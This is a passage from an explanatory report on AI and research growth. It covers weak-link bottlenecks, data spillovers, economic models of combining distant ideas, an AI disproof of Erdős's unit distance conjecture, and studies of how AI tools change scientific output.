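The thresholds also depend on how tasks combine. Under the condition above, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour without limit. For example, if AI performs 5% of a field's tasks and AI labour grows 1,000-fold, research input rises by 41%.

Many economists think this is too optimistic. A drug needs a design, a safety test and a clinical trial, and a million more designs can't replace the trial. The economist Benjamin Jones makes this objection about research, and Jones and Tonetti apply it to the economy as a whole. They call such tasks "weak links" because the slowest ones limit total output.

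The simplest version assumes that each project needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI performs a fraction f of the work m times as fast as people do, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/m)

If AI takes over half of the work and does it ten times as fast, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If AI did its half instantly, the project would go twice as fast. In general, the maximum speedup is a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work AI does. With f at 5%, the gain can't exceed about 5%, however much AI labour there is.

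Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, summarise estimates of how much automation would raise economic output. According to Charles Jones, unlimited automation of all cognitive work would raise output by only 50%, because that work accounts for roughly a third of output. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation raises output by only 4% above its normal path after 20 years and 19% after 40.

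If weak links are this strong and the automation shares stay constant, reaching the thresholds in the earlier table can't make growth explosive, because any share below 100% limits research input. This is a more serious problem for the calculation than errors in the estimates of r.

How severe the limit is depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero if tasks have to occur in fixed proportions, and one in the calculation that produced the thresholds. For values between zero and one, Tadepalli shows that a fixed number of people with unlimited AI labour can do at most

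(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times as much research as the same people without AI.

| Share of tasks that AI performs | Limit with fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Limit with σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's value |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

A field with 50% automation is therefore much more like one with none than like one with 99%. The formula also shows that the limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, so it need not stop an acceleration if automation keeps advancing. In Davidson and colleagues' network model, bottlenecks likewise don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

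Tadepalli calculates how fast AI software research must be automated to avoid bottlenecks, holding computing power and human labour constant. If λ and β are equal, progress would be steady without bottlenecks. In that case, each time the efficiency of AI doubles, the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink by about a quarter if σ is 0.61, or by half with fixed proportions. If it shrinks more slowly, the remaining human tasks eventually hold back progress, even though AI keeps improving at everything else.

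Automation alone isn't enough for a lasting acceleration either, because as AI takes over more tasks, a given amount of AI labour is spread across more of them. Efficiency also has to improve, to increase the supply of AI labour, while capabilities widen to increase the number of tasks it can do.

To estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete half of the time. On software and research tasks, this length has doubled every four to seven months. The next step is to work out what share of research tasks is still too long for AI and so left to humans. For example, if that share halves each time the length quadruples, and the length doubles every six months, the human share halves every year.

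On this measure, automation seems to be advancing fast enough. Tadepalli's estimate of the returns for capability is 3.45, well above the required value of one, although the 95% range is 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency, with returns of 1.07, is more likely to be the constraint. Across many simulations with different plausible values, AI software accelerated by itself in 49%. The result depended most on the past rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced an acceleration, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

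This is a good reply to the weak-links objection for software, but it assumes that the tasks AI can't do are the longer ones. Some short tasks may also be hard to automate, such as deciding which of two promising projects should get a month of computing power. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will matter. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need, so the earlier doubts about experiments still apply.

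The reply is weaker for other fields. METR's tasks are done on a computer, so progress on them is weak evidence of how soon AI will run a chip factory or a clinical trial. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain essential for the next ten years or so, especially where data are scarce. If they are right, better AI could reach every field and still have modest effects in most of them. Advances in software would then contribute to research in many other fields, but advances in those fields would do little to speed up software.

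### Data that help automate other tasks

The automation shares so far have been assumptions or extrapolations. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, instead model how automation arises. They ask whether spillovers can make AI take over tasks faster in producing goods and services, a question that matters equally for research.

In the model, people or machines produce data as they carry out each task, and AI learns from the data. For instance, a hospital that performs more operations collects more recordings that a surgical robot can learn from. AI's productivity at a task is proportional to the amount of relevant data raised to a power η, which is below one because each additional piece of data improves AI less. Data spillovers occur when data from one task also help AI with another.

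If tasks can easily replace each other and there are no spillovers, AI may never take over some tasks, because businesses concentrate their machines on the tasks that already have plenty of data. With spillovers, AI eventually takes over almost all tasks, as long as data from each task can help every other task, directly or through a chain of other tasks.

Spillovers have much less effect on how fast tasks are automated than on how many are. When Farboodi and colleagues made the spillovers stronger in simulations, the automated share rose to a higher level, but its long-run speed stayed the same. That speed is slow: with constant amounts of machinery and labour, and without spillovers, the share of tasks that people perform eventually falls in proportion to time raised to the power −η/(1 − η). If η is 0.2, as in their simulations, the total time elapsed must grow 16-fold each time the human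 share halves. In one example, AI takes over about 95% of tasks fairly quickly and the rest very slowly. People keep doing some of the remaining tasks, even where AI could do them, because human labour is still cheaper.

The single-field equation from the first section shows why. If all tasks are alike, data accumulate at a rate proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data. This is the same equation with β equal to 1 − η, or 0.8 in the simulations, so percentage growth slows. Data from different tasks add together, so if other tasks double the data useful for a given task, the growth rate gets a one-time boost but β stays the same.

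In Davidson and colleagues' model, by contrast, software quality, chip quality and the number of chips multiply together. Raising each by 10% gives 33% more AI labour, and improving one makes the others more valuable. This weakens diminishing returns across the whole system, which spillovers of data alone don't do. Whether spillovers compound therefore depends partly on whether one field gives another more of something it already has or improves something that multiplies the other field's work.

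The slow result also requires the stock of machinery to stay constant. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy invest part of its output in more machinery, including computing power, output reaches infinity in finite time. They prove this for identical tasks with no data spillovers. More machines produce more data, and the data make each machine more productive, so machines and data reinforce each other, as software and chips do in the other model. The economic loop causes this explosion even if additional data have steeply diminishing returns.

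The version with constant machinery could be more relevant for the next few years, when the supply of chips may be tight. Suppose a core of tasks such as programming produces data that are very useful within the core but less useful elsewhere. In this version, strengthening the links inside the core makes machines there more profitable, so businesses use more of them in the core and may automate other tasks later than they otherwise would. A simple count of links would miss this effect. If AI research works similarly, a strong software loop could take computing power away from chemistry and biology and delay the spillovers to those fields.

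## Modelling whether AI favours combinations of distant ideas

The network models described so far take the links between fields as given. In practice, somebody has to notice that an idea from one field would be useful in another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of scientists who sharpened blurred images from the Hubble Space Telescope with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening. AI could lead people to try such combinations more often, but the economists who have modelled this choice disagree about whether it will.

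### More combinations than anyone can test

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled invention as pairing existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross varieties. Each successful pair becomes a new idea that later inventors can pair with others. The table shows how fast the number of possible pairs grows. The last column assumes, for illustration, that society can test five pairs for every idea it has.

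| Ideas | Possible pairs | Possible combinations of any size | Share of pairs that society can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | All |
| 100 | 4,950 | About 10^30 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | About 10^301 | 1% |

Weitzman concluded that growth ultimately depends less on our ability to generate new ideas than on our ability to process them into usable form.

Most combinations of ideas are useless, so a huge number of them doesn't guarantee explosive growth. In a follow-up to Weitzman's work, Charles Jones treats each combination as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw. If the average recipe has a productivity of 1 and better ones become exponentially rarer, the best of the 1,024 recipes from 10 ingredients will have a productivity of about 7.5, and the best of the 10^30 recipes from 100 ingredients about 70. The second set has about 10^27 times as many recipes, but its best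 recipe is only about nine times better.

### Why people make few distant combinations

One reason is that nobody can know enough. Benjamin Jones (2009) argued in *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'* that researchers have more to learn as knowledge accumulates, and that this helps explain why doctorates take longer and more researchers collaborate. Even *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay critical of this account, notes that researchers and inventors contribute to several fields less often than they used to, and gain less when they do.

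When researchers specialise, the first combinations they lose are those between distant ideas. Suppose two specialists each know 100 ideas and have none in common. Working separately, they can form a total of 9,900 pairs, all within their own specialities. If they pool their knowledge, they can form another 10,000, each combining an idea from one speciality with an idea from the other.

Distant combinations are also riskier. According to Bazzichi and colleagues' review of earlier work, Lee Fleming found in 2001 that experiments with unfamiliar components and combinations led to inventions that were less useful on average but varied more, which allowed for breakthroughs as well as failures.

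A hypothetical example shows why this discourages people and why better prediction could change their minds. Suppose a nearby project has a 50% chance of success and is worth 2 if it succeeds, while a distant project has a 2% chance and is worth 40. On average, the nearby project is worth 1 and the distant one 0.8. A researcher with time for five projects has a 97% chance of at least one success if all five are nearby, but only a 10% chance if all five are distant.

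Now suppose an AI system can identify 90% of the failures in advance without rejecting any successes. The success rate of the remaining nearby projects rises to 91% and their average value to 1.8. For distant projects, the success rate rises to 17% and the average value to 6.8. Distant projects gain much more because almost all of them would have failed without this screening.

This reversal holds only if the AI system is equally accurate for both kinds of project. A system trained on past research will probably predict less accurately where nobody has tried anything similar.

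The distance between combined ideas is also an imperfect predictor of their value. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that high-impact papers tend to mix familiar and unfamiliar knowledge, and that patents that start new topics tend to come from local search. Broader combinations, however, are associated with higher economic value.

### AI as a way to predict which combinations will work

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, put prediction into the growth equation. With δ and λ defined as before, their version is

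Ȧ = δ · L^λ · (2^(θ·A^φ) − 1)/θ

The equation has three steps:

1. Each researcher can reach A^φ of the world's A ideas, where φ lies between zero and one. If φ is 0.5, that means 10 ideas out of 100, but only 50 out of 2,500. This is the burden of knowledge.
2. The ideas within reach allow 2^(A^φ) combinations.
3. When there are many combinations, 1% more of them lead to about θ% more discoveries. A higher θ means that researchers are better at finding the useful ones.

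AI can affect both exponents. A system that finds relevant papers raises φ, and one that predicts which molecules are likely to make safe and effective drugs raises θ.

As θ approaches zero, the equation becomes the standard one, with β equal to 1 − φ. Returns then diminish because each researcher can reach a shrinking share of what is known. If better search tools raised φ from 0.5 to 0.6, β would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and long-run growth would be a quarter faster for the same growth in the number of researchers.

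But limited access can't fully explain diminishing returns. In this version of the equation, β has to be below one, which fits the estimate of 0.2 for computer chips but not the 3.1 for the whole economy. Converting the economy-wide figure from productivity to patents gave about 1.0, which is still at the edge of what the equation allows. Giving every researcher perfect access to existing knowledge might therefore leave much of the difficulty in place.

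Raising θ has a larger effect. The next table shows the growth rate of knowledge for a constant research effort, with φ = 0.5 and δ · L^λ = 1.

| Ideas in the world | Ideas within one researcher's reach | Growth if θ = 0 | Growth if θ = 0.1 | Growth if θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9% | 10% | 15% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 19% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 1.4% | 12% | 205% |

With θ at 0.1, growth slows at first and then picks up. Agrawal and colleagues show that growth eventually picks up with any constant θ above zero, and that its rate then rises without limit. They avoid this result by assuming that θ falls to zero as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search tool to handle. Under that assumption, better AI speeds up growth for a while but doesn't change the long-run rate.

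A forecaster therefore can't use the equation to determine whether AI-driven recombination leads to explosive growth, because an assumption about θ determines the result. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues call it "trivial" to produce explosive growth in models of combinatorial search. They consider only changes in the steady growth rate, and would regard a doubling from 2% to 4% a year as transformational.

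In practice, the outcome depends on whether search tools improve as fast as the search becomes harder. The same chapter suggests that this will vary with the stage of research. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They see the greatest potential so far in design, where AI can search a well-defined space with plenty of data, as AlphaFold does. They think AI may be less able to come up with truly creative ideas. If so, AI will help less with noticing a connection between two fields than with working out the details afterwards.

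Better search also makes it more valuable to bring specialists together. With θ at 0.1, a researcher who knows 10 ideas makes 10 discoveries in a given period, so two working separately make 20. If they work together and none of their ideas overlap, they have 20 ideas between them and make 30 discoveries. With θ at zero, pooling brings no gain, because a team that knows twice as much makes twice as many discoveries.

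### Competition may send firms back to nearby ideas

Agrawal and colleagues' equation counts all combinations equally, whether the ideas come from neighbouring fields or distant ones. In the 31 October 2026 version of their paper, Bazzichi and colleagues let firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Combining more distant ideas takes longer but adds more to knowledge if it succeeds. The successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm's innovation replaces its own.

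AI performs a share of the research tasks. By assumption, it speeds up discovery whether the ideas being combined are close or distant, and it helps most when they are distant. It also makes research cheaper, so more firms enter and innovations replace each other faster. Successful combinations of distant ideas open up more opportunities for other researchers, so a firm that combines more distant ideas speeds up its own replacement.

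A firm keeps reaching further until the extra value of a slightly more distant success equals the sum of two costs. One is the lower rate of success. The other is faster replacement, which Bazzichi and colleagues express as

(u/e) · H/(r + H)

Here u is the proportional rise in rivals' opportunities when the last innovation was slightly more distant, and e measures the degree to which additional research firms get in each other's way. H is the number of innovations per year and r is the discount rate. If r is 5% and an innovation arrives every 100 years on average, H/(r + H) is 0.17. If one arrives every ten years, it is 0.67, so the firm loses four times as much from the same increase in rivals' opportunities.

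Greater automation therefore has opposing effects. AI's extra help with distant combinations pushes firms towards more distant ideas, while quicker replacement and new entrants together push them towards nearby ones. Which way firms move depends on which effect is stronger.

Bazzichi and colleagues simulate the model with a baseline set of values and a second set that makes replacement a stronger threat. In the second set, distant successes help rivals more, and additional firms get in each other's way less. Solving the equations for both sets gives these distances, in arbitrary units.

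| Share of research tasks that AI performs | Distance with baseline values | Distance with a stronger threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Almost all | 0.19 | 0.04 |

With the baseline values, the distance between the ideas firms combine peaks when AI performs about 80% of tasks, then falls by only about 1%. With a stronger threat, it peaks when AI performs about 25% of tasks, then falls by three-quarters. In this second case, once AI performs a little over 60% of tasks, firms combine closer ideas than they would without AI.

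The two columns are almost identical up to 25% automation, so we can learn little about whether firms will retreat later from how they use AI at an early stage. The values are illustrative rather than estimated from data, and the peaks aren't forecasts.

A move to nearer combinations needn't slow growth, because more frequent innovations can make up for smaller ones. In the baseline, growth keeps rising with automation. With the stronger threat, it peaks at about 70% automation, well above the level at which distance starts to fall. In a simulation with half of the tasks automated, making AI steadily cheaper relative to labour also leads firms to choose nearer combinations, but growth rises because more firms enter.

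More automation does not always lead firms to combine closer ideas. Bazzichi and colleagues prove that it never does so if successful combinations of distant ideas create no more opportunities for rivals than successful combinations of nearby ones. In their simulations, the effect also disappears when additional firms strongly hinder each other.

The model probably exaggerates the threat of replacement, because in it the whole economy uses a single intermediate good and every innovation replaces the last one. In reality, a better battery doesn't end the profits from a new drug. A distant combination is especially likely to create opportunities in markets where its inventor has no existing profits to lose, and these are often the spillovers that matter for a loop between fields.

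The model also can't show whether such spillovers compound. In the model, only the latest innovation affects researchers' opportunities, and the benefits of earlier distant combinations last only through the general stock of knowledge.

### Limited AI may favour nearby work first

Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, finds almost the opposite pattern. He represents questions as points on a line, with similar questions close together. People such as doctors use known answers to make decisions, and scientists earn rewards in proportion to how much their discoveries improve those decisions. AI can fill in the answers between two known points if the gap is within its range, but it can't go beyond them. For instance, if researchers know the effects of 10 mg and 50 mg of a drug, AI may be able to predict the effect of 30 mg but not of 100 mg.

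Suppose research costs almost nothing. In one version with convenient units, a discovery at distance d beyond existing knowledge is worth d − d²/60 without AI. Scientists choose a distance of 30, for a value of 15, because going further leaves too much uncertainty in between. If AI can fill the gap completely, the value rises to d. The choice then depends on the AI system's range:

- **Below 15:** Scientists ignore AI and keep the distance at 30, because a gap that AI could fill would be worth less than 15.
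- **From 15 to 30:** Scientists shorten the distance to match the range. With a range of 20, a discovery at distance 20 is worth 20, which is more than the 15 available at distance 30.
- **Above 30:** Scientists again match the range, but this now takes them further than they would go without AI.

The middle stage may disappear if research is expensive enough. In Gans's view, people make better decisions with AI, which more than compensates for the shorter distances.

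AI can also make it worthwhile to connect existing areas of knowledge. Suppose two known results are 36 units apart and the AI system's range is 20. A discovery halfway between them leaves two gaps of 18, both within range, so AI can then answer every question between the original two results.

A later version of the paper separates AI that helps decision-makers from AI that helps scientists. Gans finds that scientists' own AI encourages them to consolidate established areas, because it makes work there easier. Only advanced AI for decision-makers clearly leads scientists to do more novel research. *Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) finds a similar threshold for the whole economy. AI with limited coverage encourages incremental research, while broad coverage encourages distant exploration and speeds up long-run growth. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, however, highly capable AI can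 also slow growth in Gans's models, because distant exploration spreads knowledge more thinly.

### Which assumptions fit AI laboratories and public science

The models produce opposite patterns mainly because they differ in their assumptions about what AI can do and how researchers are rewarded. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that AI helps most with distant combinations from the start, so firms have no reason to avoid them until competition becomes intense. Gans assumes that AI works only within a limited range, so scientists have a reason to favour closer ideas until that range is wide. In his main model, a rival's discovery doesn't reduce a scientist's reward.

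The two models also differ in that Bazzichi and colleagues increase the share of tasks that AI performs, whereas Gans increases the range over which AI gives reliable answers. An AI system could perform most of the routine work in a laboratory and still be unreliable outside well-studied areas. AI's limited range could therefore discourage distant work now, and competition could discourage it later.

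Bazzichi and colleagues define distance as the dissimilarity between the two ideas a firm combines, while Gans defines it as how far a discovery lies from anything already known. Joining two well-understood but very different fields would span a large distance in Bazzichi and colleagues' model, but could count as filling a gap in Gans's. Gans's prediction that limited AI favours nearby work therefore isn't direct evidence against more links between established fields.

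AI companies match the assumption about rewards in *Bridging Distant Ideas* fairly well, because customers can switch when a rival releases a better model. They match the assumption of free entry less well. Leading companies compete for a limited supply of chips, so one company's additional experiments can leave less computing power for the others. This resembles the case in which firms get in each other's way and the retreat disappears. Companies can also keep their methods secret, which makes a distant success more attractive by stopping it from helping rivals, but also blocks the spillover to everyone else.

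Public science is closer to Gans's assumption about rewards. A university scientist whose discovery opens up a new area usually gains citations and reputation from the people who follow, while a firm in the other model loses its profits to them. Scientists still race to publish first, which may favour quick and safe projects. But competition gives them less reason to retreat from new areas as AI improves, so the range over which AI is reliable probably matters more. Early data on published research are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) finds that AI-assisted papers cover a narrower range of knowledge, while *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to more unusual combinations.

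Even if AI favours distant combinations, these models don't show how much it would raise the spillover strength k, which, according to the earlier productivity estimates, would have to increase roughly five- to tenfold. The doubling of distance in the baseline simulation doesn't imply a doubling of k, because firms might combine more distant ideas and still produce few results that make research in either original field more productive.

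## Testing whether AI finds useful links between fields

Models of recombination show when AI would make distant combinations worth trying, but not whether AI systems find good ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned whether they do, saying that language models had memorised almost everything people have written yet hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. In the Marginal Revolution post *Dwarkesh's Question*, the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes Patel's reasoning that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a possible cure. Tabarrok had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them, but he later became less sure.

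Patel's medical example resembles a real case. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was reading about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers close up. Papers on the disease reported that patients had thick blood and sticky platelets. Other papers reported that fish oil thinned blood and made platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other, and Swanson found no paper suggesting fish oil as a treatment. He proposed it, and a small trial three years later found that it helped patients with the primary form of the disease.

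In Swanson's method, if one literature links A to B, another links B to C, and no paper links A to C, then A and C may be worth testing together. But most such chains don't produce a useful link. If fish oil affects 50 things that doctors can measure, and each is involved in 100 diseases, there are up to 5,000 possible treatments.

*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, suggests why language models hadn't done this kind of work by themselves. They stop learning once their training ends, and they think only when somebody gives them a task, whereas people's minds keep wandering between tasks. Gwern proposes a background search with four steps:

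1. Draw two ideas at random from a large store.
2. Have one model look for a connection that isn't obvious.
3. Have another model score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that later pairs can build on them.

The search would be expensive because almost all pairs are useless. Based on the human example, Gwern guesses that it would take at most 20 times as much computing as ordinary use. But he also guesses that a good system might cost 100 times as much per task. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, so the main customers would be researchers and AI companies.

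Checking the results could take more work than producing them. Suppose one pair in 100,000 leads to a useful idea, and the scoring model accepts 90% of the useful ideas but also 1% of the useless ones. A search through 10 million pairs would then produce 90 useful ideas and about 100,000 useless ones, so people would have to examine about 1,100 ideas to find each useful one. The scoring model's false-alarm rate matters more than the number of pairs the search can cover. Mathematics is a natural place to look for early successes, because checking a proof is much cheaper than running a clinical trial.

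### A link from number theory to geometry

In May 2026, a language model made the kind of connection Patel had asked for. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI hadn't built the model specifically for mathematics, and gave it the problem while testing it on a collection of Erdős's open questions.

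Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős found that a finer grid does better. If the coordinates are whole numbers, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, since 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances and gives about 6n pairs. Larger grids make room for numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, and the total grows like

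n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

The model proved that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The advantage is tiny in practice, since n^0.014 reaches ten only when n is about 10^71, but it refutes the conjecture.

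#### What the model borrowed

Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), explain and simplify the proof. The nine mathematicians trace its main tools to algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. The construction works roughly as follows:

1. Each point in Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1.
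2. The model replaced these with numbers from larger systems. Each number in such a system has f complex coordinates, so it behaves like a point in a grid with many dimensions. Keeping only one coordinate turns it into a point in the plane.
3. Some numbers have size exactly one in every coordinate. Whenever two points in the large grid differ by one of these, their images in the plane are one unit apart.
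4. As f increases, the number of points and the number of unit distances from each point both grow exponentially.

Because of the last step, the extra exponent doesn't shrink toward zero as n grows. Suppose, to simplify, that raising f by one multiplies the number of points, n, by 1,000 and the number of unit distances from each point by 2. The number of pairs at unit distance then grows like n^1.1.

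This works only if the grid doesn't become too sparse as f increases. The number theorists Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to construct an endless sequence of suitable number systems. Others had already used such sequences to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. The method for finding numbers of size one resembles an argument that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007. The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane.

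#### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Erdős's problems, thinks the discovery needed an unlikely combination of circumstances. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant number theory. Even someone who met all these conditions could easily have given up. Sawin points out that choosing one larger number system and adding more and more points only matches Erdős's result, so there is no hint that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample of this general kind and failed.

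Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the paper's authors would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's, but nobody had any reason to assemble such a group. If Wood is right, the model contributed mainly by bringing together the necessary knowledge and continuing to try, which would have taken specialists a lot of time and coordination. Her judgement may partly reflect hindsight, since Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

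#### Which kind of spillover it was

The proof is an example of recombination because it joins a geometric construction to existing results from number theory. It also led to a direct spillover. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Bloom, Sawin and others used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. Bloom had already thought about that problem a good deal, and said people try harder once they know something might be possible.

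Sawin considered whether the method would extend to two closely related questions, the number of different distances among points in the plane and the number of unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. So far there is no sign that the result has made research in algebraic number theory more productive, which would be necessary for a loop. The episode counts as cross-field only if the forecaster lists number theory and geometry as separate fields.

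### Why famous successes don't give a rate

AI systems have solved other famous problems in 2026, but these solutions don't necessarily link fields, because the decisive tool may come from the problem's own field. An announcement that a theorem is true doesn't establish where the tool came from. For the unit distance problem, specialists traced each main idea to its origin. Where no such account exists, a forecaster should record the tool's source as unknown.

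Some apparent discoveries aren't new. In 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Smithsonian magazine reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom's website listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful and resembles the first part of Swanson's method, but it doesn't create a new combination.

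Even a reliable list of cross-field successes wouldn't show how often AI finds useful links, because it leaves out the failures. Wood notes that the unit distance result doesn't show how many times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. A reported success would look the same whether it came from 10 attempts or 10,000. OpenAI measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power, but it chose that problem because a model had already solved it.

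It is also unclear what resources a success takes. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who studies computing, complained that the company had disclosed nothing about its prompts, its training data or how much computing power it used.

Famous problems are also an unusual sample. If many specialists have worked on a question for 80 years, they have probably tried all the obvious tools in their own field, so any solution is more likely to use a tool from elsewhere. Ordinary research problems have had much less attention, and AI may solve many of them with methods already used in their field. Cross-field links could therefore be much more common among AI's solutions to famous problems than in the rest of its work.

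### What happens across whole fields

Studies of large numbers of papers avoid selecting only successes. They show what changed as researchers adopted AI, although most don't measure links between fields directly.

#### More papers on a narrower range of topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

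The researchers measured the range of topics by converting each paper into a list of numbers, as Koschnick did with historical texts, and treating the list as a point in space. They compared how widely samples of AI papers and other papers spread out. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range overall, and their range was narrower in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

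To explain this, Hao and colleagues looked at where AI was used and found that it was concentrated where data were plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding priority made little difference. The effect seems to arise because many AI users share the same starting points, rather than because individual AI papers have a narrow influence. The work that cites an AI paper covers a 3.46% wider range than the work that cites other papers.

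These results are mostly associations. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, though AI users still had higher output when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. The topic result compares samples of papers, so science as a whole could still cover more topics if AI users write many more papers. Most of the evidence predates language models, and the results for recent years are preliminary.

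#### AlphaFold2 and neglected proteins

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that the AI system AlphaFold2 had a broadening effect. In July 2021 it gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures researchers had already worked out by experiment, but they provided a lot of new information at once about the others.

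Hill and Stein used this difference as a natural experiment. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and compared the growth of research on proteins with and without an earlier experimental structure. Excluding papers that only determined structures, basic research on the proteins without one rose by 15–40% relative to the others. The new papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which is evidence that the predictions caused the increase.

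The result compares two groups of proteins, so part of it may reflect research that moved from one group to the other. Proteins with known structures made up about 8% of the database, but each had 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved protein. Given those figures, a 20% rise in papers on unsolved proteins would increase the total number of papers by about a tenth if none of it displaced other research, and would not increase it at all if all of it did.

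After AlphaFold2's release, biologists continued to determine protein structures experimentally at almost the same rate, and used its predictions to help them. In X-ray work, researchers often start from the known structure of a similar protein. When no similar structure had been determined experimentally, they could start from a prediction instead. By the end of the period, more than half of these cases used an AlphaFold prediction, counting only those that reported the source of their starting structure.

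This is good evidence of a shared-tool spillover from machine learning to several areas of biology. The spillover hasn't yet reached medicine. Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug experiments on the newly predicted proteins in three years, although those data are noisy and miss unpublished work by companies. Biologists may have to learn what a protein does before anyone can use it as a drug target. The study also doesn't test whether the resulting biology improves AI, which a feedback loop would require.

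#### Wide adoption of generative AI

*This Time Is Different* (2026) examines 4.8 million academic publications from 1950 to 2024 to see how different kinds of AI spread across 22 fields. It measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if every field has an equal share of the papers and close to one if a single field has nearly all of them. Papers that mention ready-made generative tools such as ChatGPT are the most evenly spread of any type in the study, with a coefficient of 0.451. Papers that work with the underlying algorithms are the most concentrated, at 0.656.

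The low figure is based on 16,674 papers, a small part of the full dataset. The study identifies papers by words in their titles and abstracts, so an education paper that surveys students about ChatGPT counts the same as a chemistry paper that used it to search the literature. This method also misses the many scientists who use such tools without mentioning them. The result is therefore better evidence that interest in generative AI is widespread than that the tools have improved research in every field.

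#### How the findings fit together

These studies measure different things. For example, there could be ten sciences with ten topics each, where AI users in every science crowd into the three topics with the most data. AI adoption would then be even across the sciences and users might publish more, but the range of topics would still shrink, and all of this could happen without any idea passing from one science to another.

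AlphaFold2 broadened researchers' attention because it supplied information where there had been little. Many other AI tools are useful only where data are plentiful, so they draw researchers towards well-studied subjects. This fits Gans's model, in which the range over which AI gives reliable answers determines whether scientists explore. AI is therefore likely to open up neglected areas mainly where it can produce reliable new data about them.

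Counting collaborations between specialists wouldn't show how many links AI creates. Hill and Stein cite Cavalli (2024), which found that protein-prediction laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists after the first version of AlphaFold appeared. But *This Time Is Different* reports that 19.8% of papers on ready-made generative tools had an author from computer science, compared with 37.6% of papers on generative algorithms. If a chatbot gives a biologist the help that a colleague in another department used to provide, knowledge may cross between fields more often even as joint papers become rarer.

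### Training a model on links between fields

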